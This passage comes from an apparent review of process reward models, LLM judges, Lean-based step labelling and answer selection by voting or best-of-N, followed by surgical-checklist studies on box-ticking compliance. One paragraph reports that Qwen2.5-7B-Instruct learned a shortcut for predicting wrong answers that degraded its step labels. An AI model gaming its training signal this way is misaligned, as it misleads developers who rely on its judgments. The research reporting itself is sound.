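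A calculation shows why agreement helps. Suppose each method finds the true first error 60 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of four other steps at random. Both are right in 36 per cent of cases, and both pick the same wrong step in 4 per cent. Keeping only the labels on which the methods agree therefore retains 40 per cent of them, and 90 per cent of those are right.

The calculation assumes that the two methods make unrelated mistakes. In the Qwen experiment, both relied on models from the same family, which may make the same mistakes, and the filter keeps any error on which the methods agree. The filter also tends to remove hard cases, where the methods disagree most. Anyone using it should have people label a sample of what it discards, to see which kinds of problem it is removing.

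### Language models as judges

A language model can also read a solution and label the steps directly. This worked poorly until models began to reason at length before answering. In early 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported ProcessBench scores of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, an early reasoning model.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested four much newer models in October 2026. The table's second column shows how often each model identified the exact first error on another test set, PRMBench. The last two columns give balanced accuracy at deciding whether a whole solution or proof is correct, where guessing scores 50.

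| Judge | ProcessBench (F1) | PRMBench (%) | Hard2Verify | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 83.1 | 80.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 86.0 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.8 | 47.1 | 85.5 | 83.2 |

None of the four matches o1-mini on ProcessBench, although all are far better at mathematics. This may be partly because the studies used different prompts, and probably also because the remaining disagreements are largely about what counts as an error. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. In any case, the test no longer separates strong judges from one another.

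Differences between judges are clearer on proofs at the level of university exams. Kong and colleagues tested judges on their 888 proofs, which they chose partly because a model gave inconsistent verdicts on them. GPT-5.5 passed 79 per cent of the valid proofs and rejected 73 per cent of the invalid ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 96 per cent and rejected only 38 per cent.

These verdicts also overstate how well the judges label steps. When Kong and colleagues counted a rejection only if its reasons matched the experts' analysis, GPT-5.5's figure fell from 73 to 55 per cent. The model had therefore missed or misdescribed what was wrong in about a quarter of its correct rejections.

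Running a judge several times and accepting a proof only if every run accepts it can catch more errors. Kong and colleagues use eight runs of a judge they trained. The method suits judges that rarely reject valid proofs. If eight runs made unrelated mistakes, Claude Opus 4.8 would reject 98 per cent of the invalid proofs and pass 75 per cent of the valid ones, while GPT-5.5 would pass only 15 per cent of the valid ones. In practice, runs of the same model tend to miss the same errors, so the gain would be smaller.

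Running a judge again does not supply knowledge it lacks. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested a step-by-step judge on 21 research-level proofs. The paper reports that the judge failed to verify three of the valid proofs and accepted some invalid ones that made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics look rigorous.

Outside mathematics, it can be unclear what a judge should look for. *PRO-Step* (2026) used a model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents before answering a question. People who checked 50 of the system's runs agreed with 84 per cent of the labels. A separate audit measured a stronger model's agreement with the labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, but only 0.12 for the reasoning in between. To label a reasoning step, the judge had to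 decide whether it added "new useful information", which is partly a matter of taste. Overall agreement can therefore be high even when the labels are close to random for the steps a developer wants to check.

### Learning to judge steps from verdicts alone

A model can also learn to label steps without seeing any step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called TIPS. The model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels every step and gives a verdict on whether the whole solution is correct. It receives a reward only if the verdict is right. The idea is that reasoning that finds the real errors will lead to the right verdict more often, so rewarding correct verdicts should also improve the model's step checking.

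With only 3,200 training solutions, TIPS raised the ProcessBench score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 60.3 to 85.2, about the same as the best of the four large models above. It needs outcome labels, which are easy to get only for problems with an answer key.

Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much the model's reasoning must reveal about the steps. They measure uncertainty, *H*, in bits, where a fair coin toss has one bit and a certain event has none. If the model can't predict the outcome before it starts reasoning, the bound is

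information about the steps ≥ *H*(outcome) − *H*(verdict error) − *H*(outcome given the steps)

The last term is small if knowing which steps are sound almost determines whether the answer is right. In the physics study, 65 per cent of answers were right, so the uncertainty about the outcome is 0.93 bits. Knowing whether a solution had any flawed step would reduce this to 0.35 bits. For a judge whose verdicts are wrong 10 per cent of the time, the second term is 0.47, so its reasoning must contain at least 0.12 bits of information about whether the steps are sound, out of a possible 0.99. This guarantee is modest, and the test results are better evidence for TIPS.

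The bound guarantees nothing when steps and outcomes are loosely connected, and the gains were smaller in those cases. On tasks in which an AI agent uses tools or talks to customers, the same model improved from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent at finding the first error. Agents often fail because they leave out a useful action, and then there may be no wrong step to find.

The model also has to reason before it gives its labels. When Fan and colleagues had a similar model output labels immediately, training improved its score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 when it reasoned first. Another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, quickly became better at verdicts, but its step labels improved and then got worse, apparently because it had learned a shortcut for predicting wrong answers. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdicts no longer improve and responses start getting shorter. Testing the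 model on a small set of human-labelled steps would be a more direct check.

Most of the large apparent advantage of TIPS over human labels seems to come from reasoning before judging each step, though TIPS does save the cost of the labels. Fan and colleagues list a score of 56.5 for a model trained on human labels, but that model, from the Qwen team, scored each step without reasoning first. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the same human labels to train a 4-billion-parameter model to reason before judging, it scored 83.0.

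Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained a model to solve maths problems by rewarding it for right answers. Its accuracy on similar problems rose from 30 to 47.5 per cent, but it got no better at labelling the steps of other solutions, and on several tests it got worse.

### Formal proof checkers

In mathematics, software can determine whether a step is valid. Lean, a widely used proof checker, checks proofs written in a formal language where every term has an exact definition. Each step is a command, and Lean accepts it only if the result follows from the definitions, the axioms and what has already been proved.

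Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used Lean to label proofs written in ordinary prose. They had Claude models attempt thousands of theorems, writing each step once in prose and once in Lean's language. The models could not see Lean's response, so they could not use it to correct their mistakes. In the fifth step of one six-step proof, the model claims that *yxy*⁻¹ = *x* (conjugation by *y* fixes *x*). This is true only for some pairs of elements, and the model gives no reason to think it is true here. Lean accepted the first four steps and stopped at the fifth, so the researchers labelled the prose versions of the first four steps "correct" and those of the last two "incorrect".

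In this way they labelled 152,005 steps in 10,634 proofs without any human annotation. But the labels are less exact than Lean's checks, because a step can fail when the mathematics is right and only its formal version is faulty. A second model had to judge whether the mathematics or the formal version was at fault. In an audit of an early version of the data, Claude Opus 5 disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no error in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect.

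The researchers then removed the types of failure that were usually just formal. In each of the two largest remaining groups, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 supposedly wrong steps to be sound. When Lean accepts a step, it is strong evidence that the prose is right, as long as the Lean version matches the prose, but a failure is much weaker evidence that the prose is wrong. *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses Lean to check single steps of prose proofs, likewise treats the result as inconclusive when Lean runs out of time.

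These labels were still useful. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared a small model trained on them with one trained on PRM800K by the same method. The model trained on these labels scored higher on Hard2Verify (72.8 against 63.1) but lower on ProcessBench (74.9 against 83.0), whose short solutions resemble those in PRM800K. It isn't clear how much of the gain on Hard2Verify came from Lean's labels and how much from training on proofs. Either way, a developer should choose training data that resembles the reasoning the model will check.

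If a proof checker accepts a whole formal proof, nobody needs to check its steps by hand. There is a small risk that the checker is faulty. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) notes that even mature proof checkers have had bugs that let invalid proofs through. The larger risk is that the proof is valid but proves the wrong theorem.

This can happen in simple ways. When Lean subtracts natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), the result never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The statement "*a* − *b* is never negative" is therefore provable in Lean, although it is false for ordinary subtraction. Lean would also accept a proof that every prime number divisible by 4 is greater than a million, because no prime is divisible by 4.

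Model judges can miss these mistakes too. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes two mechanical checks that found errors all of its model judges missed. The first check puts numbers into the original claim and the formal statement and compares the results. For *a* − *b* with *a* = 3 and *b* = 5, it would get −2 from ordinary subtraction and 0 from Lean. The second looks for statements that are true only because their assumptions contradict each other or the mathematical content is missing.

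The numerical check works only for theorems that a computer can evaluate, and a statement can pass both checks and still not mean what its author intended. Someone who knows the subject still has to compare the formal statement and the definitions it uses with the original question.

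## Using step scores to choose among finished answers

When a process reward model only chooses among finished answers, the model that wrote them cannot learn to tailor its answers to the scores. The reward model can still choose a wrong answer, and its accuracy has to be compared with that of a method that doesn't need one, such as majority voting.

### Counting answers and scoring them

In majority voting, or self-consistency, a language model answers the same question many times and the most common final answer is chosen. Suppose a model gets the right answer in 40 per cent of its attempts and spreads the rest over dozens of wrong answers. With enough attempts, voting will almost always choose the right answer, even though most attempts are wrong. But if 30 per cent of attempts are right and 40 per cent give the same wrong answer, adding more attempts makes voting more likely to choose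 that wrong answer.

Best-of-N selection can work even when right solutions are too rare to win a vote, because one is enough if the checker scores it highest. Lightman and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that their model solved in about 0.1 per cent of attempts, or roughly two of 1,860. Their process reward model gave the top score to a right solution, which voting would never have selected.

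Weighted voting combines the two methods by adding up the scores of the solutions that reach each answer. In the trap example, it chooses the right answer if right solutions score on average more than a third higher than solutions that fall into the trap. Uesato and colleagues found it about one percentage point better than taking the highest-scoring solution, while Lightman and colleagues found no noticeable gain. Both kinds of voting work only when a program can tell whether two answers are the same, so they can't choose between two proofs or two essays.

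### From step scores to one score

To rank whole solutions with a process reward model, developers must first decide how to combine its step scores. They can use the product, the lowest score, the last score or the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores). Suppose solution A has ten steps that score 0.95 each, and solution B has three steps that score 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70. B ranks higher by product (about 0.69 to 0.60), but A ranks higher by the other three methods.

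| Rule | Solution A | Solution B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.60 | 0.69 | B |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.70 | A |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.70 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.95 | 0.88 | A |

Multiplying the step scores is correct if each score is the probability that a step is right, given that all the earlier steps are. The product is then the probability that the whole solution is right, and it should be lower for a longer solution, which has more places to go wrong. But many scorers never give a step a score of 1. If a scorer gives 0.98 to every step in which it detects no error, a correct solution of 10 steps gets 0.82 and one of 30 steps gets 0.55. Lightman and colleagues used the product and acknowledged a slight bias against longer solutions.

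The geometric mean removes that bias, but it can hide a bad step in a long solution. A solution with 29 steps scored 0.99 and one scored 0.30 has a geometric mean of 0.95, the same as solution A. *Grounding the Score* (2026) tested five rules for choosing among eight solutions to each problem. The problems included images, and the geometric mean was the best rule or close to it.

The right rule also depends on how developers made the step labels. If the labels come from sampled continuations, each score estimates the chance of reaching the right answer from that point, so it already includes any doubt about earlier steps. If the first of five steps is doubtful and the rest are fine, all five might score 0.7. The solution has a 70 per cent chance of being right, but multiplying the scores gives 0.17. Zhang and colleagues found that, for such models, using the last score worked much better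 than using the product or the minimum, and *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports the same.

For models trained on labels from humans or a model judge, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) also reports that the last score does poorly for models trained on the human labels in PRM800K. One likely reason is that those labellers stopped at the first error. A reward model that was not trained on steps after an error may give a high score to a final step that follows validly from a false result.

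The choice of rule for combining step scores matters less among rules that suit the labels. Lightman and colleagues' model chose the right answer to 78.2 per cent of problems using the product of the step scores and 77.6 per cent using the lowest score. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, results using the last score and the product differed by at most one point on average for each of three small models.

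### The founding comparisons

Uesato and colleagues compared the two kinds of supervision in 2022 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to imitate human-written solutions and had it write 96 solutions to each test problem. They then chose among these solutions in three ways.

| Method of choosing | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a flawed step |
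|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both reward models clearly beat voting on final answers, but they differed little from each other. The last column is based on 200 correct answers per method, so the difference between 4.4 and 3.5 per cent is about two solutions.

The outcome reward model was trained only on final answers, but it reduced reasoning errors almost as much as the process reward model did. Its predictions agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time and with labels based on the final answer only 77 per cent of the time, so it had apparently learned to check steps. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer itself, but they warn that this may not hold outside maths.

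In the paper's best-known result, the share of correct-answer solutions that contained reasoning errors fell from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent. This drop does not measure the benefit of step labels, because the 14.0 per cent comes from an earlier system built on a different model. The 3.4 per cent comes from a system that imitated human solutions and then used an outcome reward model for both reinforcement learning and choosing answers.

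Reward model scores can also help determine when a system should give no answer. Uesato and colleagues withheld the answer whenever the chosen solution scored below a threshold. When they used the process reward model and withheld 30 per cent of answers, the error rate among the answers given fell from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent. Out of 100 questions, the system would answer 70 and get about two wrong. The 30 withheld answers would include about 12 wrong ones and 18 right ones. Withholding half the answers reduced the error rate to 1.5 per cent.

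Lightman and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023 on MATH, a set of competition problems. Their model wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. This time the process reward model was clearly better than the outcome reward model, which only slightly beat voting. The gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions grew. They also tested 234 questions from recent exams that the model could not have seen, with 100 solutions to each.

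| Exam | Questions | Voting | Outcome reward model | Process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 86.7% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 71.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 82.2% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (competitions) | 84 | 32.8% | 49.1% | 53.2% |
| All | 234 | 61.3% | 63.8% | 72.9% |

The outcome reward model did worse than voting on all three AP exams, where the most common answer was usually right. It did better than voting only on the competition problems, where the most common answer was usually wrong. The process reward model did best on both the exams and the competition problems, though a single question on a 45-question exam changes the score by more than two percentage points.

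### Why the two results differ

The main difference between the two studies is probably the number of step labels. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for 1,560 solutions but trained their outcome reward model on about 683,000 solutions (96 for each of 7,118 training problems). They also started the process reward model from a copy of the outcome reward model, so the two models' similar performance isn't surprising. Lightman and colleagues had step labels for 75,000 solutions and trained their outcome reward model on about ten times as many solutions.

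Lightman and colleagues then ran a fairer test, training smaller models on the same solutions with different labels. They used their large process reward model to label the solutions in place of people. One set of labels covered each step up to the first error, another covered the solution as a whole, and a third was based only on the final answer. Models trained on step labels were the best at selecting solutions at every amount of data. But the results also suggested that a few step labels would work about as well as many outcome labels, as Uesato and colleagues had found.

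In this test, outcome labels from the large model also worked better than labels from checking final answers, because a final-answer check counts a right answer from bad reasoning as a success. Some of the advantage of process supervision over answer checking therefore comes from removing those false successes, and the rest comes from showing where the error is.

Task difficulty probably contributed too, because knowing where the error is helps most on hard problems. The number of solutions matters less. The gap widened with more solutions, but the process reward model already led by nine points on the exam questions when choosing among 100 solutions to each, about as many as Uesato and colleagues used.

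Both benchmarks are now too easy to separate leading models. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports that a model with only 3 billion parameters solves 84.4 per cent of the GSM8K problems it was given in one attempt, and 89.0 per cent with a vote over 16 attempts. In *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (November 2026), Yang, Li and colleagues used GSM8K and MATH-500, the 500 problems from Lightman and colleagues' test, to study models of about a billion parameters or fewer.

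### Checkers for agents

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a checker that needs no training. A language model reads a task and two attempts at it, then scores each attempt on a 20-point scale. Ordinary judges report only the most likely score, which often produces ties. Suppose the judge gives one attempt a 60 per cent chance of deserving 15 and a 40 per cent chance of 16, and gives the other a 55 per cent chance of 15 and a 45 per cent chance of 14. An ordinary judge would score both 15. This checker averages the possible scores, weighted by probability, which gives 15.4 and 14.55.

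They also repeat the scoring and ask separately whether the attempt meets the requirements, produces the right output and avoids errors. On pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful attempt at command-line tasks, scoring 16 times instead of once raised accuracy only from 74.7 to 77.5 per cent.

On Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long command-line tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.1 per cent of single attempts. Using the checker to choose among five whole attempts raised this to 86.5 per cent. A perfect checker would have reached 92.1 per cent, so this one achieved a little over a third of the possible improvement.

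Other tests left more room for improvement.

| Test | One attempt | Judge scores each attempt alone | Kwok and colleagues' checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (maths) | 71.5% | 83.3% | 90.0% |
| HMMT (maths) | 52.0% | 63.5% | 73.3% |
| SWE-Bench Lite (software) | 23.5% | 29.7% | 33.0% |

These comparisons don't include majority voting, which is possible on both maths tests because their answers are easy to match. Voting might have produced much of the gain on those tests without a checker. It is harder to use for software, where two correct programs can look different.

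Kwok and colleagues also used the checker while agents were still working. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, and the checker chose one for the agent to carry out.

| Actions proposed at each step | TauBench | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.7% | 49.8% |
| 3 | 54.0% | 51.4% |
| 9 | 55.7% | 54.3% |

The Terminal-Bench agent here used a weaker model than GPT-5.5, so these gains don't show whether scoring actions is better than scoring whole attempts. Choosing early helps when an agent might delete a file or send a payment, because a better attempt later can't undo the damage. When only the final result matters, waiting may be better. When Uesato and colleagues chose after every step of a maths solution instead of at the end, final-answer errors rose by one to two points.

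A rising score doesn't show that an agent is on course to succeed. Kwok and colleagues scored 500 successful and 500 failed runs step by step, and scores rose almost as consistently in the failed runs as in the successful ones. The rank correlation between step number and score was 0.85 in successful runs and 0.77 in failed ones. Rank correlation ignores the size of the increase, so scores may still have risen less in the failed runs.

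### Better at steps, worse at answers

A checker can get better at judging steps while getting worse at choosing answers. Chen and colleagues trained several checkers over multiple rounds, using a model with 0.5 billion parameters. The process reward models steadily became more accurate at judging steps. But when the checkers chose among at least 50 solutions per question, every checker's accuracy at choosing answers fell after several rounds.

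A checker with high step accuracy can still choose a wrong answer, because step accuracy is an average over many steps, while best-of-N depends only on the solution with the highest score. If a checker judges 99 of 100 solutions perfectly but gives the highest score to the one it gets wrong, best-of-N will choose that wrong solution despite the checker's high average.

Chen and colleagues conclude that best-of-N is an unreliable test of a process reward model, which is reasonable if the goal is to find errors. For choosing right answers, their results suggest instead that a model's accuracy in judging steps is an unreliable measure of how well it selects. Their step test also excluded right answers with flawed steps, and they ran this comparison on only one very small model. Zhang and colleagues' reward models showed the same mismatch between step accuracy and best-of-N results.

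Step scores may also outperform whole-answer scores mostly in maths. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced Lightman and colleagues' results, left open whether they would hold outside maths. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared four kinds of reward model in 14 domains. Among those that output only a number, step scorers were no better than whole-answer scorers. Among those that write an assessment first, the step scorer was not competitive, while the whole-answer scorer improved results in every domain. Poor step labels may be part of the reason.

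A scorer that gives each answer a single score can still use the steps. Kwok and colleagues' checker takes everything the agent did as input, and Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model learned to check steps without step labels. Developers may therefore get much of the benefit of looking at the reasoning without scoring each step separately.

### Comparing methods at equal computing cost

Checking uses computing that could have produced more votes. If checking a solution takes *c* times as much computing as writing it, then *N* checked solutions take as much as *N*(1 + *c*) unchecked ones. When the judge writes as much as the solver did, *c* is about 1, so a developer can get either 32 checked solutions or 64 votes from the same amount of computing. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, cite research in which writing more solutions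 was a better use of computing than running such a judge.

Asking a small model to judge its own solutions is a particularly poor use of computing. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, models wrote eight solutions and then picked the one they judged best. This was less accurate than majority voting with the same amount of computing in all six comparisons, by 2.4 to 14.1 percentage points, although three of the differences were not statistically significant. The gap was smaller for larger models because their choices matched the majority answer more often.

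Weighting votes by step scores can beat plain voting, even when the scorer needs very little extra computation. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) describes a small network that scores each step from the solver's internal activity, which the solver has to compute anyway. With 64 solutions per problem, weighting votes by these scores raised one model's accuracy from 86.7 to 90.0 per cent on the 2025 AIME competition and from 65.0 to 71.7 per cent on HMMT. The small network's scores also worked better than those from a separate process reward model with 7 billion parameters. Each competition has only 30 problems, and the results combine four runs, so the AIME gain is four more correct answers out of 120.

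Voting can replace a right first answer with a wrong one. In *Batch-of-Thought* (2026), voting over three attempts roughly tripled the cost and reduced accuracy by 0.2 points on one test and 2.5 on another. The paper suggests that reliable gains often need 10 to 40 attempts. Yang and colleagues calculated that a perfect rule for deciding when to vote would be more accurate than voting on every question and use 23 to 30 per cent as much computing. Their practical rule, which uses signals from the first attempt, skipped 45 to 99 per cent of the votes.

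A developer can start with one attempt and, when the model seems unsure, sample more and take a majority vote. Step scores become worthwhile when more votes no longer help, especially if the right answer appears among the attempts but isn't the most common one. The case for step scores is strongest in maths, when the step labels are good and the scorer takes little compute to run. Voting doesn't work for proofs and other answers that a program can't match, so the developer has to choose between step scores and whole-answer scores.

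### When more attempts make the choice worse

Each extra attempt gives the model another chance to find the right answer, but also another chance to write a wrong one that scores well. Lightman and colleagues' appendix includes a wrong solution whose error the process reward model missed. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The model counted one successful exchange per colour, or five of the 30 possible exchanges, which gives one in six. But Bob then has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him and can return either, so ten of the 30 work and the answer is one in three.

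Suppose a fraction *p* of attempts are right, and a smaller fraction *f* are wrong but score higher than any right one. All other wrong attempts score lower than the right ones. Best-of-N then succeeds if there is at least one right attempt and none that fools the scorer:

accuracy = (1 − *f*)ᴺ − (1 − *f* − *p*)ᴺ

The table uses an *f* of one in 1,000 and compares an easy question, which the model gets right 95 per cent of the time, with a hard one, which it gets right 1 per cent of the time.

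| Attempts | Easy question | Hard question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 1% |
| 10 | 99% | 9% |
| 100 | 90% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |

On the easy question, accuracy peaks at three attempts, because a right answer is almost certain by then and further attempts only add the risk of choosing a wrong one. On the hard question, it peaks at 72 per cent with about 240 attempts. Lightman and colleagues found that on the easiest fifth of MATH problems, the outcome reward model's accuracy also fell slightly as the number of solutions grew, while the process reward model's did not.

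Weighted voting gives some protection because, with 1,000 attempts at the easy question, about 950 right solutions would outweigh a single wrong one, however high its score. *SCAN* (2025) reports that weighting votes by each solution's lowest step score worked better than choosing the solution with the highest minimum. Liu and colleagues also describe methods that lower the scores of solutions whose scores are uncertain, or limit the choice to answers that many attempts reached.

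None of these methods helps if the scorer consistently overrates a group of common wrong answers. Before choosing *N*, developers should measure accuracy at several values of *N* on questions with known answers, separating easy questions from hard ones. They should repeat the test whenever the model that writes the solutions changes.

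## Requiring steps of people and noticing box-ticking

Suppose 300 of an agency's 1,000 analysts look for past cases before they forecast, and are right 80 per cent of the time. The other 700 don't look, and are right 60 per cent of the time. Citing a past case is therefore a useful sign of a good forecast. The agency then makes citing one compulsory, and 600 of the 700 add a past case to reports they have already finished. Compliance rises from 30 to 90 per cent, but the agency's forecasts are still right 66 per cent of the time. Analysts who cite a past case are now right 67 per cent of the time and the rest 60 per cent, so the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 7.

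If the 700 had really looked for past cases, and if looking was why the others were accurate, the agency would have been right 80 per cent of the time. Someone who sees only the compliance figures can't tell which of these happened. Hospitals had this problem on a large scale when governments required them to use a checklist.

### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. For example, staff confirm the patient's identity, introduce themselves by name and role, and count the sponges.

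Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals, from Seattle to rural Tanzania. They tracked 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent, and the rate of major complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent. Staff took all of six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics in the hour before the incision, for 34 per cent of patients before the checklist and 57 per cent after.

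Deaths fell from roughly 56 to 32, and the study had no control group. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them (the Hawthorne effect). The improvement remained significant after Haynes and colleagues adjusted for whether an observer was in the operating room, but teams without an observer also knew about the study.

Britain's National Health Service launched a national programme within weeks of publication. From July 2010, the Canadian province of Ontario required hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, studied 101 of its hospitals. For each one, they compared a three-month period ending three months before the checklist was introduced with one starting three months after. The risk of death, adjusted for differences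 between patients, was 0.71 per cent before and 0.65 per cent after. Complications went from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations after June 2010.

In the Ontario study, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20 per cent fall to a 3 per cent rise. This is compatible with a modest benefit, but not with anything like the halving of deaths in the first study.

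Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010 as part of a national safety programme. Hospitals trained their staff, put up charts showing how often each operating theatre used the checklist, and sent people to national meetings twice a year to share what worked. In *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland*, Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues analysed 6.8 million hospital admissions with an operation from 2000 to 2014. Mortality fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the programme, 0.069 points a year while hospitals were introducing the checklist, and 0.019 points a year afterwards. By 2014 it was 0.46 per cent, whereas it would have been 0.72 per cent if the earlier trend had continued. Patients who had no operation showed no such improvement.

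| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Scotland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 7,688 | 215,711 | 6.8 million |
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% | 0.76% (in 2000) |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% | 0.46% (in 2014) |
| Measure of compliance | Six safety measures, 34% to 57% | Hospitals' own reports, 98% or more | None |

### Four explanations for the difference

The first possible explanation is box-ticking. Hospitals in Ontario reported their own compliance, usually through a nurse in the operating room, and the government published the figures. The government did not require team training, although 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort. Haynes and Gawande, who helped to develop the checklist, argue in a 2019 debate, *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?*, that England had the same problem. They say an early mandate without support led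 to very high rates of documentation but only patchy meaningful use of the checklist. Box-ticking is a plausible explanation for Ontario, but Urbach and colleagues had no direct observations to test it.

Haynes and Gawande also think that the Ontario study was too short, and a comparison with Scotland supports them. Mortality in Ontario fell by 0.06 percentage points between two periods whose midpoints were nine months apart. While Scotland was introducing the checklist, its mortality fell at a rate equivalent to 0.05 points in nine months. The two studies' results therefore differ much less than their conclusions. A study would need about 290,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as Ontario had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent. But mortality in Ontario may already have been falling before the checklist was introduced, and the study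 did not measure the earlier trend.

Low baseline risk is a weaker explanation. According to a summary on the US Patient Safety Network, Ontario's rates of death and complications before the checklist were already similar to those in earlier studies after the checklist, so there may have been little left to prevent. But 61 per cent of Ontario's patients had day surgery, which is rarely fatal. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71 per cent, higher than the 1.5 per cent in the first study, and it fell only to 1.58 per cent. Among emergency patients it fell from 4.51 to 4.12 per cent, which wasn't statistically significant either.

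The last explanation is that the early studies exaggerated the benefit. In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach and colleagues note that many checklist items had long been standard practice in North America. Requiring people to do what they already do should not halve deaths. They also complain that critics blamed Ontario's hospitals for using the checklist badly and hardly considered that it might not work.

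Studies that compare patients by how fully staff completed the checklist can be especially misleading, because staff tend to skip it in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. At one Dutch hospital, staff fully completed the checklist for 39 per cent of operations. Compared with the period before the checklist, the odds of death were 77 per cent lower for patients with a fully completed checklist and 57 per cent higher for those with none of it completed.

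In a made-up example, 8,000 of 10,000 patients have a 0.5 per cent risk of death and the other 2,000 have a 5 per cent risk. Staff complete the checklist for 45 per cent of the low-risk patients and 15 per cent of the high-risk ones, which is 39 per cent overall. Even if the checklist has no effect, 0.85 per cent of the patients with a complete checklist will die, compared with 1.75 per cent of the others.

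The eight-hospital, Ontario and Scottish studies avoid this problem by including patients whether or not staff completed the checklist. They still can't separate the checklist's effect from that of whatever else changed at the same time. For instance, Scotland's programme also aimed to prevent infections and blood clots. In the 2019 debate, Urbach and Dimick found only one published randomised trial, which introduced the checklist at different times in different parts of two hospitals. Complications fell, but deaths did not fall significantly. Urbach and Dimick object that the trial left out patients whose teams were supposed to use the checklist but didn't.

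Deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 22 per cent in the South Carolina hospitals that completed a voluntary programme of coaching and team training, but did not change significantly across the state as a whole. Hospitals that finish such a programme may simply be better at improving, as Haynes and Gawande accept. Together, the studies are consistent with a small benefit in the first year that grows where hospitals support the checklist, or with no benefit if something else about Scottish surgery changed after 2008.

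### Do hospitals with better process scores have fewer deaths?

Haynes and colleagues published results for each of their eight hospitals, so we can compare process scores with deaths. The process score here is the share of patients for whom staff took all six recommended safety measures. Hospitals 1 to 4 were in high-income countries.

| Hospital | Process score, before and after | Complications, before and after | Deaths, before and after |
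|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94%, 94% | 11.6%, 7.0% | 1.0%, 0.0% |
| 2 | 4%, 55% | 7.8%, 6.3% | 1.1%, 0.3% |
| 3 | 31%, 51% | 13.5%, 9.7% | 0.8%, 1.4% |
| 4 | 67%, 64% | 7.5%, 5.5% | 1.0%, 0.6% |
| 5 | 0%, 0% | 21.4%, 5.5% | 1.4%, 0.0% |
| 6 | 1%, 18% | 10.1%, 9.7% | 3.6%, 1.7% |
| 7 | 47%, 92% | 12.4%, 8.0% | 2.1%, 1.7% |
| 8 | 0%, 52% | 6.1%, 3.6% | 1.4%, 0.3% |

Before the checklist, hospitals with higher scores had somewhat lower death rates (a correlation of −0.37). This is weak evidence because there were only eight hospitals, and wealth could explain the correlation. The four hospitals in richer countries had an average score of 49 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for the others, and probably also had better equipment and healthier patients.

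There was almost no correlation (−0.09) between the rise in a hospital's score and the fall in its death rate. If better scores had caused the improvement, deaths should have fallen most where scores rose most. But eight hospitals are too few to rule out a real relationship.

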